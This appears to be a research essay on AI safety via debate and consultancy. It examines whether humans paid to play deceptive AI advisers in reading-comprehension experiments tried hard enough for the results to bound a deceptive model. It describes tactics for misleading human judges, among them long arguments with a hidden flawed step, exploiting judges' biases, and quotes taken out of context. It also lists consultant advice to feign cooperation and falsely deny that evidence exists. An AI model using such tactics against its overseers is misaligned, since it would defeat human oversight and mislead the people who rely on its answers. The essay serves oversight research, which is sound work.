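# Are human stand-ins for deceptive AI trying hard enough to be informative?

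## Why do researchers hire people to play a deceptive AI, and what could the results prove?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot check. AI companies train their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, they will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, where a reader who does not understand the science has no way to reward the better version. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI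 Security Institute (AISI), also lists raters' limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in training.

Advice is hard to judge when the adviser knows more than the person it advises and might mislead them. To find out whether people can still reach the truth in that position, researchers need an adviser that misleads, and until about 2023 they mostly hired a person to play one. This person is paid to convince a judge that an assigned false answer is correct. The judge, a person or sometimes a model, must pick the right answer while knowing less than those who argue. If judges mostly see through the human deceivers, they might also see through a deceptive model, but drawing that conclusion requires some reason to think the human deceivers were skilled and tried to succeed.

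### Debate, consultancy and the information gap

Most of these experiments derive from a proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) to train two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem, because each agent has a motive to raise whatever damages the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to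 refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

The debate proposal doesn't require either agent to lie, and both may defend the same answer. But experimenters usually give one side the true answer and the other a false one, so that every debate contains a deceiver.

Consultancy, the baseline for debate, is the same exercise without the opponent. A single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time, and the judge asks questions and decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a lone expert who may or may not be honest tries to please a person who cannot check the facts.

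The adviser needs an advantage over the judge, and in 2018 no AI system was better than people at arguing about anything interesting. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the arguing side more knowledge instead of better reasoning, by letting it see a source that the judge cannot. This difference in knowledge is called the information gap. Researchers have most often created it with stories from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions on texts that take perhaps half an hour to read. The debaters read the story, while the judge gets only a brief look at it or sees only the passages that the debaters choose to quote. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave the judge 90 seconds. Careful readers have already settled the right answers, so the experimenters can score the judge.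 Michael calls the general design sandwiching, and it tests whether the procedure raises a non-expert's accuracy to an expert's.

A question from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) shows what the deceiver's job looks like. It asks about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of humans. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its master, and the false one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters who are after them. The writer defending the false answer quoted a real line, in which the machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. From the plural "masters" and the wish for undamaged captives, this writer made up the inference that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer objected that the story never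 mentions bounty hunters, which is true but hard to prove, because no quotation can show that something is absent. But the same writer had also found a line in which the machine explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. In a consultancy, a judge facing the dishonest adviser would have heard the argument about the plural noun but wouldn't have learned of that line without a lucky question.

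### Why people stood in for models

The practical reason for using people was that models argued badly. Irving and Askell (2019) wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the AI systems of the day were far from able to hold real debates in natural language, and proposed having people play the AI debaters until the systems caught up. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" method in research on human-computer interaction, where a person secretly plays the machine, though here the person's role would be no secret. Researchers could then study hard questions about judges, such as how biased they are and whether training helps, without waiting for better AI.

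Researchers at New York University used people for the same reason. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) describes their first study as an "oracle setting", in which skilled people with good incentives wrote the arguments. Models of the time handled long texts too poorly to show whether the research direction was promising. The group used human debaters again in the next round because models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting", as Bowman (2023) said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. These debaters were on the university's payroll, and worked for "cookies and praise" where a model would have received a reward signal. When Michael and colleagues tried GPT-4 in the same role, judges did better against it when it argued for a false answer than when it argued for a true one.

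That last result points to the other reason for hiring people, who can play a liar on request. Companies train their assistants to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues suspect that this training partly explains why GPT-4 was a weak dishonest adviser. The difficulty has persisted in later models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) states its central finding in its title. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, but still required each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning. They feared that two debaters tuned to be truthful would otherwise drift into saying the same thing in different words. A person assigned the false answer understands the task at once, but may not try hard at it.

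People may also be reluctant to lie. This is partly why Irving and colleagues assigned the lie in their experiments. If the human players could choose, both might be honest "purely out of inclination", and the experiment would then test nothing.

In later experiments, models argue in place of people. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people on scientific and technical claims outside their expertise. No text was hidden from these judges; the gap between them and the models was in general ability. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues still cite the all-human experiments as evidence on when debate works, so the quality of the deception in those experiments matters.

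### When a human result bounds a model

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines how a structured argument for an AI system's safety might rest on debate. Such an argument needs a worst-case estimate of how often judges would be fooled. Testing judges against human deceivers seems like a way to get one, and it helps to write down the assumptions involved in applying the results to a model.

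Fix the questions, the rules and the pool of judges. Let S(a, e) be the share of judges who end on the wrong answer when they face a deceiver of ability a who puts in effort e. Effort is the time and thought that goes into the deceiving. Ability is how well the deceiver would do with nothing held back. An experiment with hired people measures S at a single point, S(a₁, e₁), where a₁ and e₁ belong to the people hired. The quantity of interest is S(a₂, e₂), for a capable model that is trying to deceive. The human result is an upper bound on the model, a level of deception that the model could not exceed, if

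S(a₂, e₂) ≤ S(a₁, e₁).

This follows when S never falls as a or e rises, and when a₁ ≥ a₂ and e₁ ≥ e₂. That is, more ability or effort never hurts the deceiver, and the human has at least as much of both as the model. If any of these conditions fails, the experiment no longer gives any reason to believe the inequality, though it may still be true. For example, a very able person who makes little effort might still out-deceive a less able model that makes more.

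The condition that S rises with both ability and effort is plausible. A more able deceiver can always copy a weaker one, so the best play available cannot get worse as ability grows, although the deceiver's actual play can. A more elaborate lie gives an opponent more to attack, and Michael and colleagues noticed that their judges usually ruled firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Someone who tries hard by inventing a lot may therefore do worse than someone who stays vague. Practice and feedback should correct most of this, so the condition is less safe to assume for people doing the task for the first time.

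The other two conditions, effort and ability, are separate, and money affects them differently. Suppose hired writers mislead 20% of judges at the effort their pay motivates, the same writers would mislead 35% at full effort, and a capable model would mislead 50%. A better bonus could raise the result from 20% towards 35%, but no bonus would raise it to 50%. An experimenter who sees only the 20% cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from low effort and how much from lack of ability. A large enough budget can also buy ability, by hiring better deceivers or paying for months of practice, but within a single session pay can change only how hard a given person tries.

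Researchers have known about both shortfalls from the start. Irving and Askell warned that human debaters might perform badly "either out of inclination or ability", and that this would do the most damage if it affected only the lying side. They were especially concerned about subject experts, who may have spent their careers learning to explain things truthfully and have no practice in building a consistent false story. Four years later, Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed winning dishonest strategies they were "not able to figure out", a limit on ability (a₁), or might "give up too easily", a limit on effort (e₁). They added that such failures are hard to spot in the transcripts, because a reader would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

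In this scheme, willingness to lie belongs with effort. Someone who could tell the damaging lie but would rather not will make the same mild argument as someone who didn't bother to think of it, and a larger reward might change the outcome in both cases.

A poor prompt can leave much of a model's ability unused, much as low effort does for a person. Getting a model to perform at its full ability in a test, by prompting, training or sampling many attempts, is called elicitation. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have prompted GPT-4 well enough to bring out its skill at deception. An upper bound has to cover what the model can do after proper elicitation.

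### Why a bad result tells more than a good one

If deceivers who barely tried still misled a large share of judges, the result would be bad news for oversight, because more skilled or motivated deceivers would do at least as well. The poor quality of the deception would make the result more worrying. If the same deceivers failed, the result would show only that this much deception was not enough. It would not show that oversight works against more skilled or motivated deceivers, whose success rate could be almost anything.

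Irving and Askell saw this asymmetry. They expect alignment to get harder as systems improve, so they thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one. Their main worry about human experiments was that these "would say an alignment scheme works when in fact it does not". Underpaying the deceivers therefore adds noise and also biases the results toward showing that a scheme works.

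Human stand-ins also have some weaknesses that no bonus will fix. In 2018 the OpenAI group built a game in which two players argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and the honest player won most of the informal matches. Irving and Askell were wary of reading much into this, because a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, which is easy for someone looking at a real cat and hard for someone inventing a dog. Liars also take longer to write, so Michael and colleagues held back each pair of speeches until both were in. A model that lies fluently at any speed wouldn't have these tells, so an experiment that leaves them in understates what such a model could do.

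On a question with two answers, a judge who tosses a coin is wrong half the time, so the reference point is S = 50%, where the arguments have left the judge no better off than guessing. A dishonest consultant might reach that level by saying nothing useful, though sensible judges take evasiveness as a sign of lying. Rates below 50% can still be bad for anyone who means to rely on the verdicts. If deceivers who make little effort succeed 30% of the time, the judge accepts three in ten false answers even without a serious attempt at deception.

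Weak deceivers distort comparisons between procedures less than they distort absolute accuracy. Irving and Askell hoped that findings about which way of arguing works better would carry over to future systems even where the percentages did not. Weak deception may hide part of debate's advantage over consultancy, because nobody in a consultancy rebuts the lies. Michael reports that in experiments with AI debaters, judges became more accurate in debate as the debaters grew more skilled. In the first such experiments on consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant grew more skilled, partly because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With a better calibrated judge, debate was still the only procedure in which accuracy clearly rose with skill.

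### The honest side is hired too

So far S has depended on one hired person, the deceiver. That is right for consultancy, where a dishonest session contains a deceiver and a judge. In a debate, the researchers also hire an honest opponent, so S rises with the deceiver's ability and effort and falls with the opponent's.

Debate complicates this asymmetry because a high S may mean either that the lies were good or that the honest debater did not bother to look for the decisive passage. Low effort on the honest side can make debate look useless when it isn't, so a negative result is convincing only if there is some evidence that the honest debaters tried hard enough.

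There is evidence that participants in debate experiments often fall short. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, in which even the layperson who watched the whole exchange believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake, which would have been easy to correct. In the next attempt the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the liar. On a larger scale, Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of their judges' wrong decisions, allowing more than one per debate. In 46% of these debates the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make, so the results also depend on the judge's attention.

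Michael and colleagues prefer a hopeful reading of the 46% figure, in which stronger debaters would not make these mistakes, so debate should improve as debaters do. They add that the dishonest side would presumably improve too, and that only further experiments can show which effect is larger. I would put more weight on this second point. We can't tell from the error count how S changes when both sides improve together, and for the same reason a larger bonus for everyone in a debate could move S either way.

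The problem also affects how to interpret the early negative result, which found that written arguments for both answers did not help judges. That result reflects the performance of the writers defending the correct answer at least as much as that of the writers defending the wrong one. Bowman called it only "a very slight update" towards thinking debate hard to use in practice, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied that longer debates could probably handle the same questions.

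### Upper bounds, lower bounds and attacks

An observed rate of deception is most naturally read as a lower bound, which holds no matter how hard the deceivers tried. If hired consultants mislead 30% of judges, then a deceiver with more ability and effort can mislead at least 30% of similar judges on similar questions.

An upper bound on deception must also hold for deceivers who were not in the experiment. Irving and colleagues call honesty the best strategy if the honest agent wins "against any liar". Their test with machines shows what it takes to get near that standard. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two players then took turns revealing pixels, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. Both chose their moves by a search that tried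 10,000 continuations per move and consulted the judge along the way. The experimenters ran the game with all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. The honest player still won on 88.9% of images. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, that share dropped to 74.4%, so the liar's success rate more than doubled. Both players searched equally hard, so neither low effort nor reluctance can explain these figures, which come close to a true upper bound for that judge and that game.

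Nobody can run this search on a human judge, who cannot be reset and consulted 10,000 times before each sentence. Researchers who use human deceivers must instead assume that the people they hired found the best lies available. Irving and Askell suggest ways to make this assumption more believable, such as letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the winners, but they concede that doubt will remain about whether a better strategy exists.

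Proving that an attack exists takes much less evidence, because one method that repeatedly misleads judges is enough, even if many other deceivers were idle or inept. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report finding such a method in debates between people, mostly about physics problems. As Michael and colleagues summarise it, the dishonest debater builds a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong, but neither can confidently identify the faulty step, and the judge may have no way to tell the argument from a sound one of similar length. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates about stories, so an attack that works under one set of rules and questions may be rare under another.

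In a more recent example, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's case exploited a cognitive bias in the judges, and 119 of 188 (63%) sided with that debater. Another eight judges based their decisions on inconsistencies in the debate, and only two of them sided with that debater. Sensing the bias did little to protect judges. Of the 13 whose written reasons alluded to a bias, 8 still chose the biased side, about the same proportion as among those who mentioned no flaw.

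## What were the hired writers paid to do, and did they mislead anyone?

The New York University group ran two experiments in 2022 in which freelance writers stood in for a deceptive AI. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired writers to produce short arguments for true and false answers to questions about a story. In the two-turn study, they hired writers to attack those arguments. Both papers report who was hired, what they were paid and how they learned their results, so readers can examine fairly closely how much deception the pay produced.

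### The stories and their wrong answers

The questions in both studies come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset also used in many of the later debate experiments. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to provide questions that nobody could answer by skimming. They hired 22 freelancers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, to read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, mainly old science fiction stories, and write ten four-option questions on each. The writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that careful readers found clear but most hurried readers got wrong. The hurried readers had 45 seconds with the text, long enough to search for a keyword, and answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

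The collection has 6,737 questions. Half of them form the "hard" subset, the questions that most hurried readers got wrong. Readers without a time limit did much better. On a sample of 367 questions, the majority vote of three new readers matched the official answer 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on the hard ones. This difference between hurried and unhurried readers is the information gap in the experiments.

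The wrong answers in these experiments were tempting before anyone argued for them. Parrish and colleagues cut each question to two options, one right and one wrong. They kept a wrong option only if at least three of five hurried readers had chosen it or more than half of the careful readers had named it the best distractor. Judges would therefore have made many mistakes even if no one had tried to mislead them.

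### Fifty cents for a false answer

The writers for the single-turn study came from Upwork, a freelancing platform. The group picked 26 of 112 applicants for a trial, and 24 finished it. The trial paid $36 and included a tutorial with ten worked examples, followed by ten arguments to write on a new story. Two of the study's authors scored each entry on how convincing the arguments were, how useful the quotations were and how closely a judge would need to read. The group hired the top 14.

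Each writer worked on up to 26 stories. For each question, the writer defended one assigned answer in at most 500 characters and backed it with one to three quotations. The assigned answer was true about half the time. Writers earned a flat $18 per story, which took about an hour. Five judges then voted on each question, and the writer earned another $0.10 for each judge who chose the defended answer if it was true, or $0.50 if it was false. The group set a higher rate for false answers because they are harder to defend.

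Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story, which brought earnings to about $21 an hour after Upwork's fees. Around 70% of the money therefore didn't depend on the judges' votes. The average bonus also gives a rough idea of how often the false answers won. A writer produced about 14 arguments per story, so if half were for false answers, winning every vote would have earned about $21 in bonuses. An average of $7.43 implies that false answers got about 27% of the votes. At that rate, defending a false answer earned a bonus of about 68 cents and defending a true one about 36 cents, so the scheme did favour arguing for false answers.

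The range of bonuses matters more than the average for estimating an upper bound. Bonuses for a story ranged from $2.90 to $15.30. With 14 arguments split evenly between true and false answers, a writer would have had to persuade about two in three judges on the false ones to earn $15.30, even if every judge had chosen the true ones. The highest bonus may reflect a confusing story more than a skilled liar, since the writers worked on some questions that the group later removed as ambiguous. Even so, a capable deceptive model would be more like the best writers than the typical one.

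The writers were less like deceivers than they first appear, because they did not know for certain which answers were false. They found out only when the results came in and they saw which bonus they had earned. Someone who has read the whole story can usually tell. Pang and colleagues found that individual readers without a time limit agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time. But a writer in doubt may have argued for a false answer sincerely. This probably spared some writers the discomfort of lying. It also gave them less reason to plan a lie, for example by working out which passage in the story would defeat their case and how to steer the judge away from it.

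The paper's example shows what this produced. The question asks what clearly showed that Si, a retired space pilot, was humble. The right answer is that he didn't realise people at a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The false one is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the false answer quoted three real passages and argued that Si doesn't care for symbols of prestige and wants only enough money for life's necessities. All of this fits the story, but the argument never describes anything Si did at the banquet, even though the answer is about his behaviour there. A judge who looked for that would notice it was missing.

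### Judges did about as well without the arguments

For the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues recruited 194 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each judge had 90 seconds with the story, and three judges answered each question in each of three conditions. In the first, judges saw only the story. In the second, they also saw the quotations that the writers on both sides had picked, and could click on one to jump to its place in the text. In the third, they saw the writers' arguments as well. The paper reports accuracy separately for each way a wrong option could qualify for the experiment.

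| How the wrong option qualified | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers fell for it, and careful readers named it best distractor | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers fell for it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers named it best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The top row covers about half of the questions. In that row, 28.3% of judges chose the false answer after reading the arguments, and 26.7% chose it when they had only the quotations. In all three rows, judges were less accurate with the arguments than with the quotations alone, by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points. The judges were misled in the sense that more than a quarter of their votes went to the false answer, but the study gives very little sign that they chose it because of what a writer wrote.

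Even the comparison with quotations is imperfect, because the writers chose the quotations, about half of them to support a false answer. The only judges free of any deceiver's influence were those who saw only the story, and they were the least accurate. Together, the quotations and arguments from both sides raised accuracy by 1.0 to 5.2 points.

Many judges may have barely read the arguments. Two arguments could total 1,000 characters, which would take most people around 40 seconds to read. Yet the median judge spent 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 seconds on one without, so judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 reported using the arguments and 21 reported ignoring them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers the group could not classify. Accuracy did not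 differ between judges who said they read the arguments and those who said they ignored them.

The judges were generally attentive. Parrish and colleagues mixed in trick questions whose wrong answer came with material from an unrelated question, and the median judge got 88.9% of the trick questions right. But judges can't be misled by a lie they skip, so a low rate of deception here could come from the 90-second limit as easily as from weak writing. The researchers did try limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds on an earlier group of judges and found almost no difference.

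### Adding a counter-argument

A false argument might persuade a judge simply because nobody answers it. To address this, Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study had writers rebut the existing arguments, so that the judge could read both each side's case and a rebuttal of it.

The researchers advertised for content writers and asked applicants about any experience with persuasive writing, especially about fiction. From 32 proposals, they invited 15 people to a paid trial, and 14 completed it. The number hired is 10 in the main text and 12 in the appendix, so most of those who completed the trial were hired. Everyone hired had an average score of at least 3.3 out of 5. On the scale for the counter-argument, a 3 meant it would convince someone with limited information, and a 4 meant it would convince even someone who could see the story.

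Base pay was again $18 per story. Three judges voted on each question, and a writer defending a true answer earned $0.20 for each judge who chose it. A writer defending a false answer earned $0.75 for each judge who chose it or abstained, so they could earn the full bonus by leaving every judge unsure. Bonuses were based on votes from a pilot, in which judges gave their final answer after up to five minutes with the story. A misleading counter-argument therefore earned a bonus only if it still persuaded or confused judges after they had some chance to check it. Bonuses averaged $7.20 per story, and total pay was a little over $20 an hour.

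For the main task, the group kept the 16 most accurate of the 32 pilot judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. These were better judges than those in the single-turn study and had more time, which should make deception harder. They could also abstain, but at first their bonuses made this worthwhile only if they were less than 60% sure of the answer. The judges were overconfident, so the group raised the threshold to 75%.

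| Judges' incentive | What they saw | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60% | With arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain below 75% | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75% | With arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

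Under the weaker incentive, judges were wrong 3.2 percentage points more often with the arguments than without them. Under the stricter one, the difference disappeared. Reading the counter-arguments barely changed the error rates, which after the opening arguments alone were 20.4% under the weaker incentive and 13.3% under the stricter one. None of the effects on accuracy was statistically significant, though with 16 judges the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The judges' confidence also hinted at deception. Under the weaker incentive, those who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong, and less often confidently right, than those who did not.

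The design gave the false side little chance to run a coherent deception. A writer from the first study began its defence, and a writer from the second had to build on whatever the first had left. The new writers were also told to concentrate on rebutting the argument in front of them rather than make an independent case for their own answer. A single deceiver would plan the opening with the rebuttal in mind, and might save a quotation for the second turn or avoid a claim that the opponent could easily disprove.

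### How hard did the writers try?

Neither study measured effort directly. There are no records of time spent per argument, and no group of writers worked for a different bonus, so the effect of a higher rate is unknown. Evidence of effort has to come from the hiring, the feedback and the arguments.

The hiring was fairly selective, particularly in the first study, but it selected for good writing. Assessors considered whether they found an argument convincing, and applicants didn't have to show that it would mislead real judges. Once hired, writers could check a dashboard that showed how many judges had sided with each argument while they wrote the next round. The second study had only two rounds, so its writers had one chance to adjust. Parrish and colleagues report no comparison between early and late arguments, which would have shown whether the writers improved.

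Pang and colleagues, from the same research group, were stricter with the people who wrote the original questions, and dropped two of them for falling below a quality threshold. Neither debate paper describes a similar rule for a writer whose false answers persuaded nobody. Such a writer lost some bonus but kept the base pay and apparently the job.

There is one small sign that the writers could have been more persuasive. In the single-turn study, judges chose an answer 4.2 percentage points more often for each additional quotation supporting it, and 1.2 points more often for each ten additional words. Answers with longer arguments were no more likely to be correct. Writers could use up to three quotations but used 2.4 on average. These are only correlations, and the answers with more quotations may simply have had more support in the story. Still, a writer determined to win votes would have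 had little reason to use fewer than three. In the two-turn study, several judges also reported choosing the option with the more detailed answers, a habit that a deceiver who knew of it could exploit.

The most direct evidence is a set of quality ratings from the two-turn paper. Four of its authors read four randomly chosen stories in full and graded every argument and counter-argument about them from 1 to 10, where 10 was the best possible argument. Two people graded each question. The graders asked themselves whether they could think of something more convincing the writer could have written, and Parrish and colleagues present the ratings as a measure of whether writers made "the best effort they reasonably could". Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for true answers and 7.2 for false ones, while counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1.

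These grades rule out the worst case, in which freelancers wrote nonsense for the false answers and took care only with the true ones. The gap between the two sides' opening arguments is only 0.3 points, while two graders of the same question typically differed by more than a point. In addition, 85% of the counter-arguments for false answers responded clearly to the argument they were meant to rebut, compared with 90% for true answers.

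The grades are seriously limited as evidence for an upper bound, though, because the top of the scale is the best lie the grader could think of. If neither the writer nor the grader can find the argument that would fool most judges, the writer still gets a high mark. The scale therefore cannot measure what a more able deceiver would do. It also mixes up effort and ability, because a 7 could go to a talented writer who stopped early or to a mediocre one who worked hard.

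The graders had read the whole story and were looking for weaknesses, while a judge had about a minute and didn't know which side to distrust. An argument that looks crude to someone who knows the story can still persuade someone who doesn't. The paper doesn't compare the grades with the judges' votes, so neither the average grade of 7.2 nor the 2.8 points the graders thought were still available can be converted into a number of judges misled.

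Parrish and colleagues also point out that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so a grader is more likely to have preferred a different argument when the answer is false. Part of the shortfall for false arguments may therefore reflect graders' taste rather than weaker writing. The grades support the modest conclusion that the false arguments were competent work by people who made a reasonable effort for $20 an hour.

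### Judges always heard both sides

Neither study can show how much harm the false arguments did, because judges who saw arguments always saw one for the true answer and one for the false answer. The studies therefore measure only the combined effect of the two. On the largest group of questions in the single-turn study, adding the arguments changed judges' accuracy by −1.6 percentage points. That would happen if the true arguments did nothing and the false ones lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, in which case the writers deceived hardly anybody. It would also happen if the true arguments raised accuracy by 20 points and the false ones lowered it by 21.6, which would mean the writers of the false arguments were very effective but faced opponents who were nearly as good.

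To separate the two, some judges would have to see only the false argument, as they would with a dishonest adviser in a consultancy. Parrish and colleagues did not include this condition because they wanted to know whether debate helps. But they released 2,944 arguments about 112 stories, half of them for false answers, which could be used to test it.

The judges could also look at the story itself, which gave them some protection that neither writer controlled. They could click on a suspicious quotation and read the lines around it, which is the obvious defence against the most common trick in the collection. In an analysis of the strategies used on 20 questions, writers defending true answers mostly pointed to facts in the text, while those defending false ones sometimes took facts out of context and sometimes lied. Michael and colleagues later removed the judges' access to the full story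 and let them see only the passages that the debaters quoted.

### Some of the false answers were not clearly false

The graders also noticed that the questions fell into two groups. Many had one right answer and one plainly wrong answer, which put the writer assigned the wrong one at a strong disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the two arguments seemed more evenly matched. Several graders thought these questions were debatable, with one answer better or more complete than the other but neither false. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make this kind of reading test especially hard for debate.

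Pang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 questions by the reasoning needed, and 27.8% required the reader to interpret something or recognise symbolism. The question about Si's humbleness seems to be one of these. A judge who decides that indifference to gold watches is the better evidence of humility disagrees with the answer key, but it would be a stretch to say the judge was deceived.

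About 9% of readers disagree with the official answer even after reading the whole story at leisure. That figure comes from questions with four options, so it doesn't transfer exactly, but some of the 20% to 30% of judges who chose the "false" answer would have chosen it anyway. Counting them all as victims of deception overstates what the writers achieved. These questions are also weak evidence of how well judges resist a lie about something they could in principle check.

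### What the authors and their critics made of it

The papers' caveats are mostly about debate, and only marginally about whether the deceivers were good enough. In the single-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues call the experiment limited in scope and not strong evidence against debate in general. They suggest that the arguments didn't help because each writer worked independently, so the true argument didn't expose the flaws in the false one. The two-turn study tested the simplest form of that explanation and didn't support it. That paper suggests that debate might still work on other material, such as highly technical tasks, but warns that on reading questions it could make judges less accurate when they have little incentive to abstain.

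When Bowman announced the first result on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, a commenter called TLW asked whether a question with high-quality arguments for several answers wasn't just a bad question. Bowman replied that in most cases one of the arguments was quite misleading, and that readers under the time limit couldn't reliably tell which. With no time limit and no arguments, readers got about 90% right. This is a fair defence of the questions as a whole, but the graders' remarks about debatable cases, published six months later, suggest that TLW's objection applies to some of them.

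Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates about a short story, raised a difficulty for honest debaters. When a question depends on implied meaning, people often don't know why they read a text the way they do, because they rely on prior expectations and many small cues of style and word choice that they can't lay out for a judge. Evidence spread thinly over ten quotations is just as hard to present, since the honest debater has to explain how much each one counts and that they add up, while a deceiver needs only one vivid passage. Barnes guessed that the main obstacle in Bowman's experiment was too few rounds of argument, rather than this difficulty. If she is right about questions about implied meaning, a false answer can win even when the person defending it isn't very skilled.

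Bowman had described the writers as "well-incentivized, skilled", and no one who replied asked whether they had enough reason to deceive well. That description is fair by the standards of online piecework, where a bonus worth two-fifths of the base pay is generous, but it is harder to accept if the writers are supposed to represent an adversary whose whole purpose is to mislead.

Bowman conceded in the same thread that debate will fail on at least some non-trivial questions, and said the group wanted to know whether it fails gracefully, with every outcome either correct or a draw. The two-turn results allow a partial check. When the group gave judges who saw arguments a stronger reason to abstain, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%, so roughly half of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers.

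## Did skilled debaters mislead judges better than hired writers?

In 2023 the New York University group replaced its freelance writers with competitive debaters, who took turns in written exchanges with a judge. A dishonest debater facing an honest opponent won 16% of the time, while a dishonest consultant working alone won 40% of the time. False answers in the two 2022 studies received between 13% and 32% of the votes, but judges would probably have cast most of those votes without any argument.

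A few years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had played the dishonest debaters themselves and changed the rules each time a lie worked. They published few numbers, but by the end they had found a kind of deception they could not stop.

### How the New York debaters worked

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team who had competed for at least a year, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They served as both debaters and judges, on different stories, so the people who invented lies had also been lied to as judges.

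The judge began each session by stating how likely each of two answers was, almost always close to 50–50. In a debate, both sides then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and took turns after that. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The judge could see which quotations were verbatim, so debaters could misrepresent or omit a passage but could not invent one. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions, demand particular passages and report new odds, which the debaters saw. Consultants had twice the space but otherwise followed similar rules. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

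Dishonest debaters had a harder job than the freelancers, who only had to write 500 characters for a false answer. A debater had to defend a false story for as long as the judge kept questioning it. But the debaters also had an advantage, because they could see from the judge's changing odds whether a lie was working.

### What the debaters stood to gain

Participants were university employees. The judges' hourly pay did not depend on their scores, and what the researchers offered for doing well was a place on a leaderboard. There were separate leaderboards for judges, for debaters with the right answer and for debaters with the false one. A debater's score for a session was

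score = log₂(p),

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's answer. A judge who ends at 50% gives the debater −1, a judge who ends at 90% gives −0.15, and a judge who ends at 5% gives −4.3.

Under this rule, a bad loss lowers a deceiver's score much more than a convincing win raises it. Suppose a bold lie leaves the judge 90% confident in it half the time and 5% confident the other half. It would score about −2.2 on average. A timid defence that always leaves the judge at 30% would average about −1.7 without ever misleading anyone, so a debater who cared only about the leaderboard should choose it. Competitive debaters may simply have tried to win, but the scoring did not reward whoever deceived most often.

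The debaters got a lot of practice. The study ran from February to August 2023, and after every session the participants learned the right answer and wrote down why they thought they had won or lost. The group also met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong. Advice for dishonest consultants included claiming that the story contained no evidence for the other answer if a judge asked for some, and seeming cooperative, especially once the judge grew suspicious.

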